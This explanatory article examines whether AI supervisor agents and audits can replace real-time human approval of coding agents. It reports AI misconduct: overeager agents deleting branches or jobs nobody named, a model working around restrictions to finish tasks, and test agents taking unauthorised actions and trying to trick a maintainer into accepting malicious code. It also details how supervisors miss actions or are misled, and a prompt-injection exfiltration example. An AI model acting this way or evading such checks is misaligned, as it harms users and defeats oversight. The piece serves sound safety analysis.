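# Can AI supervisors and after-the-fact audits replace people watching autonomous AI systems in real time?

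## What does it mean to hand oversight to an AI supervisor or to an audit?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools to do things like run commands, edit files, search the web or make payments. Given a request such as "fix this bug", it makes a plan, carries it out and revises it when a step fails. Each use of a tool is an action. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the request to the final result. A transcript is the stored record of a run, which contains the messages, actions, tool results and sometimes the model's written reasoning.

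In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh point out that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to reach the goal. What the agent does can differ from what the user asked for, either because the plan doesn't fit the goal or because the execution doesn't follow the plan. Passi and Singh treat such failures as a normal feature of these systems. Oversight means noticing the failures and dealing with them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. It happens in real time when a person watches or approves an agent's actions while there is still time to stop them.

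*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. According to its companion report on agents, it is impossible for people to approve each action as the chains of actions grow longer, and leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI. One substitute for a person watching in real time is a supervisor agent, a separate AI model or model call that judges another agent's actions and can block them, pause the run or raise an alarm. (It is also called a "guardian agent", as in Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*.) The other is a post-hoc audit, in which people, AI or both examine the results and the transcript after the agent has acted.

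### One request, four ways to go wrong

Programmers keep shared code in a repository, and a branch is a line of work inside it that someone can develop without disturbing the rest. As Coding for Reproducible Research's *Remote Branches with GitHub* explains, a branch can be in the local repository on one programmer's machine, in the remote repository that the whole team uses, or in both. Deleting a local branch affects only that machine, while deleting a remote branch removes it for the whole team.

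A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern that matches the old-looking ones, and issues a command to delete them. This example is from *How we built Claude Code auto mode* by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which adapted it from an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. Anthropic says the command should be stopped because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive, and the user may have meant only local branches. The issue is authorization scope, meaning what the user has permitted the agent to do, to which objects and within which limits.

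The damage the command does depends on the branch. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes a button that restores the branch behind a closed pull request (a proposal to merge a branch into the main code). That procedure doesn't cover a branch that never had a pull request, and the work on it may survive only if a colleague has a copy.

Anthropic distinguishes four causes of a dangerous action, and any of them could produce this same command:

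- Going beyond what was asked. The agent works toward the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour.
- An honest mistake. The agent treats a shared branch as its own, or otherwise misjudges what the action will affect.
- Hijacking by planted instructions, known as prompt injection. Somebody has hidden an instruction in a file or web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows it.
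- A model pursuing its own ends. The deletion serves a goal that nobody gave the agent.

A blocked command does no harm, whatever caused it, but the cause matters for what people do next. If the model was overeager, a clearer request may fix the problem. If planted text hijacked the model, somebody should look for that text and for other runs that read it. If the model was pursuing its own goals, the rest of its work would be in doubt too, including its written account of that work. Anthropic tuned its supervisor to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples, and wrote that it was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice at the time.

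Overeagerness is harder to separate from a model pursuing its own ends than the list suggests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a long-running model that had worked around restrictions to finish its assigned tasks. Users had set the model's goals but hadn't asked it to ignore limits. OpenAI concluded that steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. It built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.

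### Three arrangements

When a person approves each action, the agent stops before running the delete command, shows it to the user and waits. The user knows what they meant by "old branches" and can refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. The weakness of this method is approval fatigue, where people who face many prompts stop reading them.

With a supervisor agent, a second model reviews the command along with the user's request. If the supervisor blocks the command, the agent is told and can try something narrower, such as deleting only local branches, or ask the user. Passing a decision to a person is called escalation. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users now get this supervision by default.

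If an audit is the only oversight, the command runs. An hour or a month later, a person or a model reads the transcript, finds that shared branches are gone, and reports it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes consulting a person only after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". The same applies to an audit that finds the loss of a branch nobody can restore.

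Even when an audit recovers nothing, it can change how the agent behaves on its next run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people use patterns across many cases to retrain or redesign a system. An audit may, for example, lead to a rule that the agent must never delete a remote branch unless the user has named it.

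Organisations rarely have to choose just one form of oversight. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of automated monitoring that lead to a human response, along with audits of internal traffic. Anthropic used a model to re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, in effect an AI audit of work that people or a supervisor had approved. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) acknowledges that one system may need retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight.

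People stay involved when oversight is handed to an AI supervisor or an audit, but they are further from the agent's individual actions and see less of them. Somebody writes the rules the supervisor applies, including which servers count as trusted and which deletions are off limits. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats setting such guardrails as a mode of oversight in its own right, alongside real-time monitoring and periodic audit. Practitioners already do this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set constraints before giving the agent a task and worked on plans with it, as well as monitoring runs and reviewing results. Somebody also has to answer the supervisor's escalations, and somebody has to read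 the audit's findings and have the authority to act on them.

### What each arrangement supplies

Passi and Singh say that effective oversight has four components. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work. Observation is seeing and interpreting the agent's steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its final output. Control is the power to direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools or forbidding a course of action. Intervention is stepping in on time to pause, redirect or shut down the agent, or to roll back its work.

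Intervention depends on the other three components. A pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders of the agent systems they observed mostly supply intervention and sometimes control, partly because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than a usable account of the agent's work. Their evidence comes from fieldwork, including observation in a computational biology laboratory, so the four components are better treated as a checklist than as a measured result.

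The approval prompt in the branch example has this imbalance. It gives the user a veto at the right moment and some control, but it may show only a command and a pattern. The user must then work out on their own which branches match the pattern and who is using them.

A supervisor agent is better at observation, at least of the material its designers give it, because it can check each command against the request as fast as the agent works. It can also intervene at once. Its control consists of the rules people have given it. Its knowledge is more doubtful. Passi and Singh had in mind human users, who at least know what they meant, whereas a supervisor has to infer that from a few words. When Anthropic examined its supervisor's misses, it found that in most of them the model had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In the branch case, that would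 mean the supervisor recognizing a mass deletion but accepting "clean up" as permission. People also lose sight of routine actions, and the *Singapore Consensus* warns that operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

An audit offers the most to observe. The auditor can have the complete run, its consequences and time to ask the user what "old" meant. An auditor who sees only the finished product loses this advantage, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. An audit also comes too late to control the run, so the only intervention left is to undo whatever can be undone.

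### Five steps to catching a failure

Gaube and colleagues break catching a failure into preconditions: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and a workable intervention must exist. They wrote about human overseers, but much the same sequence applies to a supervisor agent or an auditor. Here is how it applies to the deleted branches.

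1. The failure leaves a trace. The record contains the delete command and enough detail to show which branches it removed.
2. The checker sees the trace. An audit that opens one run in fifty will probably never reach this one.
3. The checker recognises the trace as a failure: a deletion of colleagues' work, where it might have passed for tidying.
4. Someone or something responds, by blocking the command or by acting on the alarm.
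5. The response comes while it is still possible to stop the harm or undo it.

An error can go unrecognized even when everything is visible. A researcher in the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied described how every label can shift by one video frame when an agent moves data between two programming languages, because one starts counting at zero and the other at one. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, but each label may describe the wrong moment.

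All five steps must succeed to catch the failure in time, so the chance of catching it is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. Here p₁ is the chance that the failure leaves a trace, p₂ is the chance that the checker sees the trace if there is one, and each later term is the chance that its step succeeds if all the earlier ones did. If, for illustration, each of these chances were 90%, the overall chance would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To reach 90% overall, each step would need to succeed about 98% of the time.

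Oversight can fail because of one weak step, even when the other steps work well. If an audit succeeds 90% of the time at each of its first four steps but has only a 10% chance of restoring the lost work, it prevents lasting harm in about 7% of cases. Seeing every trace and recognising every failure would raise that only to about 8%. The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with a supervisor's test scores. A test that presents the supervisor with a series of commands mostly measures recognition, and gives little evidence of whether the dangerous action would have reached the supervisor or whether anybody would have answered its alarm.

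An audit can catch failures that a supervisor misses. If each misses 20% of failures and their errors are independent, together they would miss only 4%. That combined rate rises toward 20% when their errors are correlated, meaning that they miss the same failures more often than they would by chance.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions or runs that a checker lets through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions or runs that it wrongly stops or flags. Misses are harder to count, because users usually notice a wrong block but may never notice a miss. One way to estimate the miss rate is a seeded test, which places known bad cases among real ones and measures how often the checker finds them.

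Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. A checker in effect gives each action a suspicion score and blocks everything above some cut-off. Harmless and harmful deletions can look much alike, so their scores overlap, and a lower cut-off blocks more of both. Giving the supervisor better information, such as which branches other people are using, can reduce the overlap.

Anthropic published figures on the trade-off between false blocks and misses in one product. The product's supervisor starts with a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, then more slowly reviews whatever the filter flags and writes out its reasoning. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and misses on 52 real overeager actions.

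| Version of the supervisor | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower look | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check reduces wrong blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 acceptable actions. It also more than doubles the miss rate, although with only 52 cases the difference is five or six actions.

How readily a supervisor should intervene depends on the harm done by disrupting a good run and by missing a mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests live oversight in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor must either let the agent proceed or replace the action with another, and it may intervene only once per run. Under its instructions, breaking a run that would have succeeded and letting a mistake pass both count against it.

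The choice is even harder when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the full Anthropic supervisor performs as it did in its tests. It would stop about 8 of the 10, along with about 40 harmless actions, so roughly five in six blocks would be wrong. That is tolerable if the agent needs only one retry after a wrong block, as Anthropic reports is usually the case. If a person had to review all 48 blocked actions, approval fatigue could set in again.

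## How much does a person approving each action catch?

Whether a supervisor agent that misses 17% of dangerous actions is good enough depends partly on what the people it replaces would have missed. Before making automated approval the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tried to measure what people miss. It published the result when it announced the change in August 2026.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

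Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

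The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's supervisor, which Anthropic calls a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 sessions, the classifier blocked a command that the tester approved. The tester refused a command that the classifier allowed in only 6 sessions, and some commands got past both. With this many testers, chance could shift the human figure by about two percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the difference.

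People also did worse later in a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so these figures compare different people at different points rather than following the same people as they tire. Testers who clicked fastest may have reached their fiftieth prompt soonest, which could account for part of the drop.

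Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which makes their catch rate hard to interpret. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random, without reading them, would catch about 3% of the dangerous ones. The comparison is rough because testers and users are different people, but it suggests that some testers were reading the prompts early on and hardly any were by the end.

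### What users do when the prompts keep coming

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own coding agent, Codex. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom can't explain that rate.

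The steps users take to stop the prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Only 5% allow any shell command, but another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is almost as permissive. If those two percentages are of all active users, nearly half had stopped reviewing shell commands; if they are only of the users who had written a rule, about a quarter had. At some point, 62% of users had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

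Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits among Codex users: switching to a mode without restrictions, approving commands they don't fully understand, or writing rules that are far too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" allowed every command that begins with "python". These people worked at a company that builds agents, so inexperience is a weak explanation.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was too uninformative for the user to judge, and some reports fit both descriptions. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The reports show that a user can read a prompt attentively and still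 not know what they are agreeing to. Because they cover only accidents, they can't show how often prompts prevent them.

When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, about thirteen times the rate at which they reject individual permission requests. Plans are easier to judge because they cover the whole task in ordinary language and usually arrive when the user has just been thinking about what they want. The user may also see only one plan where they would see dozens of permission prompts. The higher rejection rate suggests that people still care what the agent does.

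The two percentages measure different things, though. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and few of the rejected plans would have been dangerous. People evidently read plans and have opinions about them, but they might not notice a dangerous step, and the plan may not mention it.

People describe themselves as more careful with prompts than the experiment found them to be. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the point of working faster if "every 10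 seconds I have to click something".

### Which way the study's limits push

The testers had no stake in the code, which probably lowered their catch rate. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some testers may have read the dangerous command and approved it anyway because they knew the environment was disposable. Owners of the code would presumably do better than 13.6%, but this study doesn't show by how much.

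Other features of the design probably helped the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more attentive. The planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas deleting a colleague's branch can look like tidying. Every session also contained one dangerous command, while a real user may go through many sessions without meeting any. Planting a single command also leaves open whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester catches about one command in seven, a difference that would matter to an organisation choosing its reviewers.

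Anthropic also commissioned the study of its own product and used the result to justify a product decision. The most obvious risk is that the commands resembled those the classifier was built to block, which would make its 89% score too high. That alone would not make the testers' 13.6% too low, so Anthropic's commercial interest is more of a reason to doubt the classifier's score than the testers'.

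Real sessions provide a partial check on the experiment, because their users did own the work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. The rate was 2.6 times as high with manual approval, which also did worse in the experiment, where people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. The two ratios measure different things, and the comparison of real sessions is limited because users chose which mode to work in, perhaps for different kinds of task, and a model graded the harm. The evidence that manual approval does worse therefore seems stronger than the evidence for how much worse it does.

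People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people who didn't work in software to allow or deny every action of an AI assistant during a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond the assigned task. The participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

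| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants |
|---|---|---|
| People approving every action | 1,053 | 34 |
| Unacceptable actions | One swapped prompt per session | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt contained | A command | A plain-language description |
| Share of unacceptable actions caught | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Inattention explains only part of the remaining 40%. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't asked for but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the catch rate is about 68%. The result suggests that ordinary people can catch bad actions tolerably well when the prompts describe consequences in words they understand, the session is short and bad actions are common. However, this was a small simulation with no real money or data at risk, and the results don't separate the effect of clear wording from that of frequent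 bad actions.

Yan also tested whether filtering helps. For a second group, a model approved the safest actions and sent participants ten others, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven, slightly more than the group that saw every action. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked the least, but all three groups reported a high sense of control.

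### Why attention fails

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem among operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An approval click has the same weakness, because it shows that somebody responded but not that they read the request.

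Bainbridge's other argument concerns knowledge. A company automates a decision because the computer makes it better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the computer is getting it right. The operator can't follow every decision at the computer's speed, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. (Bainbridge also expected operators' skills to fade with disuse.)

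Permission prompts give a person time to review each action, since the agent waits for an answer, but the person still has to know enough to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver has to assess each step as an expert would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and everything it has done so far. The approver is usually also the user, who has other work to do.

In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when the targets are rare. In the original study, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training offers little protection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

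Actions that call for refusal can be about as rare among approval prompts as targets were in Wolfe's rarer condition. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval under the old system. The automated reviewer refused 7 of those 720, or about 1%.

One of the two main accounts of why people miss rare targets is that they demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, even though they can still tell targets from distractors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that attributes the misses mostly to this shift. In several tasks, the shift appeared only when people were told after each trial whether they had been right, because they then kept learning that there had been nothing to find. Someone approving an agent's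 actions gets a crude form of this feedback each time they approve one and nothing bad happens.

The other explanation for missing rare targets is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 trials. They gave participants no feedback and occasionally asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed the target more often when it appeared in 10% of trials than in 50%, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained most of the difference. If this explanation is right, fewer prompts and shorter sessions would help approvers more than sterner warnings.

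Neither account has led to an easy fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect, including having two people do the same search and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also produced more false alarms.

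These results explain only part of the testers' performance, because understanding a shell command is different from finding a letter on a screen. In the laboratory, rarity alone typically raises the miss rate to 30% or 40%, but the testers missed 86%. The additional misses presumably happened because the commands were hard to read, mistakes had no consequences for anyone, and the testers were in the habit of clicking to approve.

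Developers differ in how closely they watch an agent at work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 watched less, although they were heavy users: all worked with agents at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. They rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of looking at its reasoning. They preferred to review the finished product, for which they had developed four shortcuts:

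- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

The first of these makes the 39% rejection rate for plans somewhat less promising, because carefully reviewing a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. The last means that people check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

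Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their participants also gave agents fairly small tasks, so not watching had few immediate consequences. Interviews with 17 people, most of them at one company, can document such habits but can't show how common they are or how many errors go unnoticed as a result. Someone with the same habits would risk more if an agent ran for hours.

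### Careful review is a different job

Some developers do read everything. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," one told Dhanorkar and colleagues, explaining that coworkers make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code works. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. How closely people check seems to depend a good deal on the consequences of a mistake, and the testers in Anthropic's study had no reason to check closely.

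Close human review stopped an agent's malicious code in July 2026, during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

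This person's role was very different from clicking through prompts. They looked after the project, and deciding whether to accept a stranger's proposal was their task, not an interruption to other work. Instead of approving each of the agent's steps, they controlled a single point that its work had to pass before it could affect the project's users.

Nobody at the institute was watching the steps as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a run. It warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

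One refusal does not establish a catch rate, and experts such as radiologists and airport screeners also miss things. Still, it is much easier for a supervisor agent to match a user who approves 97% of prompts than to match a maintainer who examines each contribution before accepting it. The 13.6% figure does not show how often that maintainer would have let the code through, because the testers were doing a different job.

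## How does a supervisor agent decide what to let through?

The maintainer who rejected the malicious code had only one point to guard. A supervisor agent could check everything an agent does, but every check takes time and money, and most actions, such as opening a file, can do little harm. Its designers have to choose which actions it judges, what information it gets and what happens after it blocks one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described these choices for their coding agents, and their choices differ on several points.

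### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier takes the user's place at the permission prompt. Anthropic launched it on 24 March 2026 with a classifier that apparently ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model, as Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. According to the current documentation from Anthropic, each action goes through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies usually decides the outcome:

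1. Claude Code compares the action with rules that the user or their organisation has written. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or demand a prompt.
2. If the action only reads something, or edits a file inside the project, it goes ahead. Users can review such edits later through version control. A few protected files, such as the agent's own settings, are an exception.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, edits outside the project and the launching of other agents.

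Steps 1 and 2 need no AI model, which makes them fast but inflexible. Auto mode keeps narrow user rules but suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive option through unchecked, and offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier.

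The command that deletes old branches would normally reach step 3, where the fast filter checks it and, if the filter flags it, the slower stage described earlier reviews it. Both stages read the same material and differ only in the final instruction. The security blog mbgsec (2026) pointed out that this design uses reasoning to avoid false blocks but not to avoid misses. The slower stage reviews only what the filter flags, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter let through, but it can add to the misses by clearing one that the filter flagged.

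The classifier works from rules in ordinary English. By default it trusts only the working folder and the shared repositories already connected to it, and an organisation can add its own servers and storage to that list. Anthropic ranks the rules in four levels:

- Hard blocks apply whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the trusted area.
- Soft blocks cover destructive or risky actions that a user might legitimately want, such as force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared branch.
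- Exceptions lift a soft block for routine cases, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.
- Explicit user intent lifts any remaining soft block, but only if the user's message specifically describes the action the agent is about to take.

Most of the difficulty is in the last level. "Clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from the company's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block that, because the user never named the job and it may have belonged to someone else. Anthropic says the classifier did stop another case, in which an employee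 asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

Users can also tighten the rules as they go. If they write "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, even if the agent decides the restriction has served its purpose. An approval normally covers only one action.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of the permissions that agent defences leave open, suggests that auto mode gives the user's words considerable weight. The researchers made an agent propose particular tool calls by placing instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and recorded which calls auto mode blocked. When they moved the same instructions into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tested. This is roughly how the rules are meant to work, but it means that the protection depends on the message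 really coming from the user.

### What follows a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is given the reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the rule. It is also told to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, have included a blocked action since mid-May 2026.

Claude Code's auto mode switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and resumes once the user approves the action in question. Wrong blocks count toward the limit of twenty. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions, as it did in Anthropic's test, wrong blocks alone would reach that limit after about 5,000 actions. A long run could therefore need a person even if the agent did nothing wrong.

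Sometimes there is no person to ask. When Anthropic launched auto mode, any unattended run that reached the limit on blocked actions ended. According to Anthropic's current documentation, unless the developer has supplied another way to request approval, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. This keeps one misjudged action from wasting a night's work. But it also means that repeated blocks no longer stop a run nobody is watching, when they might have been the only sign of trouble.

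### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit files in a designated folder and run local commands, without network access. It must ask permission to do anything else. The request goes to the user in manual mode, or to a separate agent with a narrower job in Auto-review.

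OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *AuthorityLens* (2026), which maps who holds authority in agent systems, similarly describes the reviewer as taking over the user's power to make a binding decision, though it can itself perform only read-only checks. Trębacz and colleagues say they didn't leave the decision to the main agent because developers optimise that agent to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

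The snapshot of 10,000 actions mentioned earlier breaks down as follows:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| – refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, while auto-review did so three times. This 240-fold reduction fits the company's statement that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox. The figures also describe the original release. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* that on 5 August 2026 OpenAI tightened the defaults for models with strong hacking abilities.

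The snapshot measures how rarely the system interrupts people. It can't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes or how much harm the 9,280 unreviewed actions caused. A sandbox limits where an agent can do damage, but it doesn't prevent bad edits inside those limits. For example, an agent could ruin a day's unsaved work in the project folder without leaving the sandbox, so the action would never be sent to the reviewer.

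Unlike Codex, Claude Code sends most shell commands to its classifier, even when they affect only the project. Both supervisors would probably review the command to delete remote branches, because Codex needs network access to run it. A shell command that deletes the project's own files would normally go only to Claude Code's classifier.

OpenAI's reviewer explains its refusals to the agent, which must then find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. Old refusals drop out of that window, so occasional wrong ones don't add up over a long run the way they do in Claude Code. A user can approve a refused action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse it again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

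### What the supervisor sees

A supervisor needs enough information to understand an action, but too much may lead it to accept a wrong account of that action. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's own explanations and the results its tools return.

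This mainly prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user "implicitly approved" something earlier. Removing tool results also keeps the classifier from reading instructions that a stranger has planted in a file or web page. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads a file telling it to send the project's secret keys to a web address, and then tries to do so. The classifier never sees the file, but it can block the action because it sees secrets going to an outside address. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the main agent, which still has to read those results.

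The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to delete a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, possibly because a short transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but without the user's messages it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic didn't publish the size of these differences, and its set of real overeager actions had only 52 cases, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

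OpenAI's reviewer sees more: the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also look things up, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It could find "abc123" in the earlier search results, but it is also exposed to anything the agent or a stranger has written in the material it reads. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, but don't say whether the extra material was the cause.

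Auto-review doesn't use the agent's private reasoning, but another OpenAI monitor does. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that analyses the tool use and reasoning of the company's internal coding agents and sends suspicious cases to people. This system has the best evidence of why an agent acted, but it reviews sessions after they end, too late to block anything.

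Anthropic has since given its classifier a few more facts. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also receives information on whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository, because an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public. Software collects these facts directly, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

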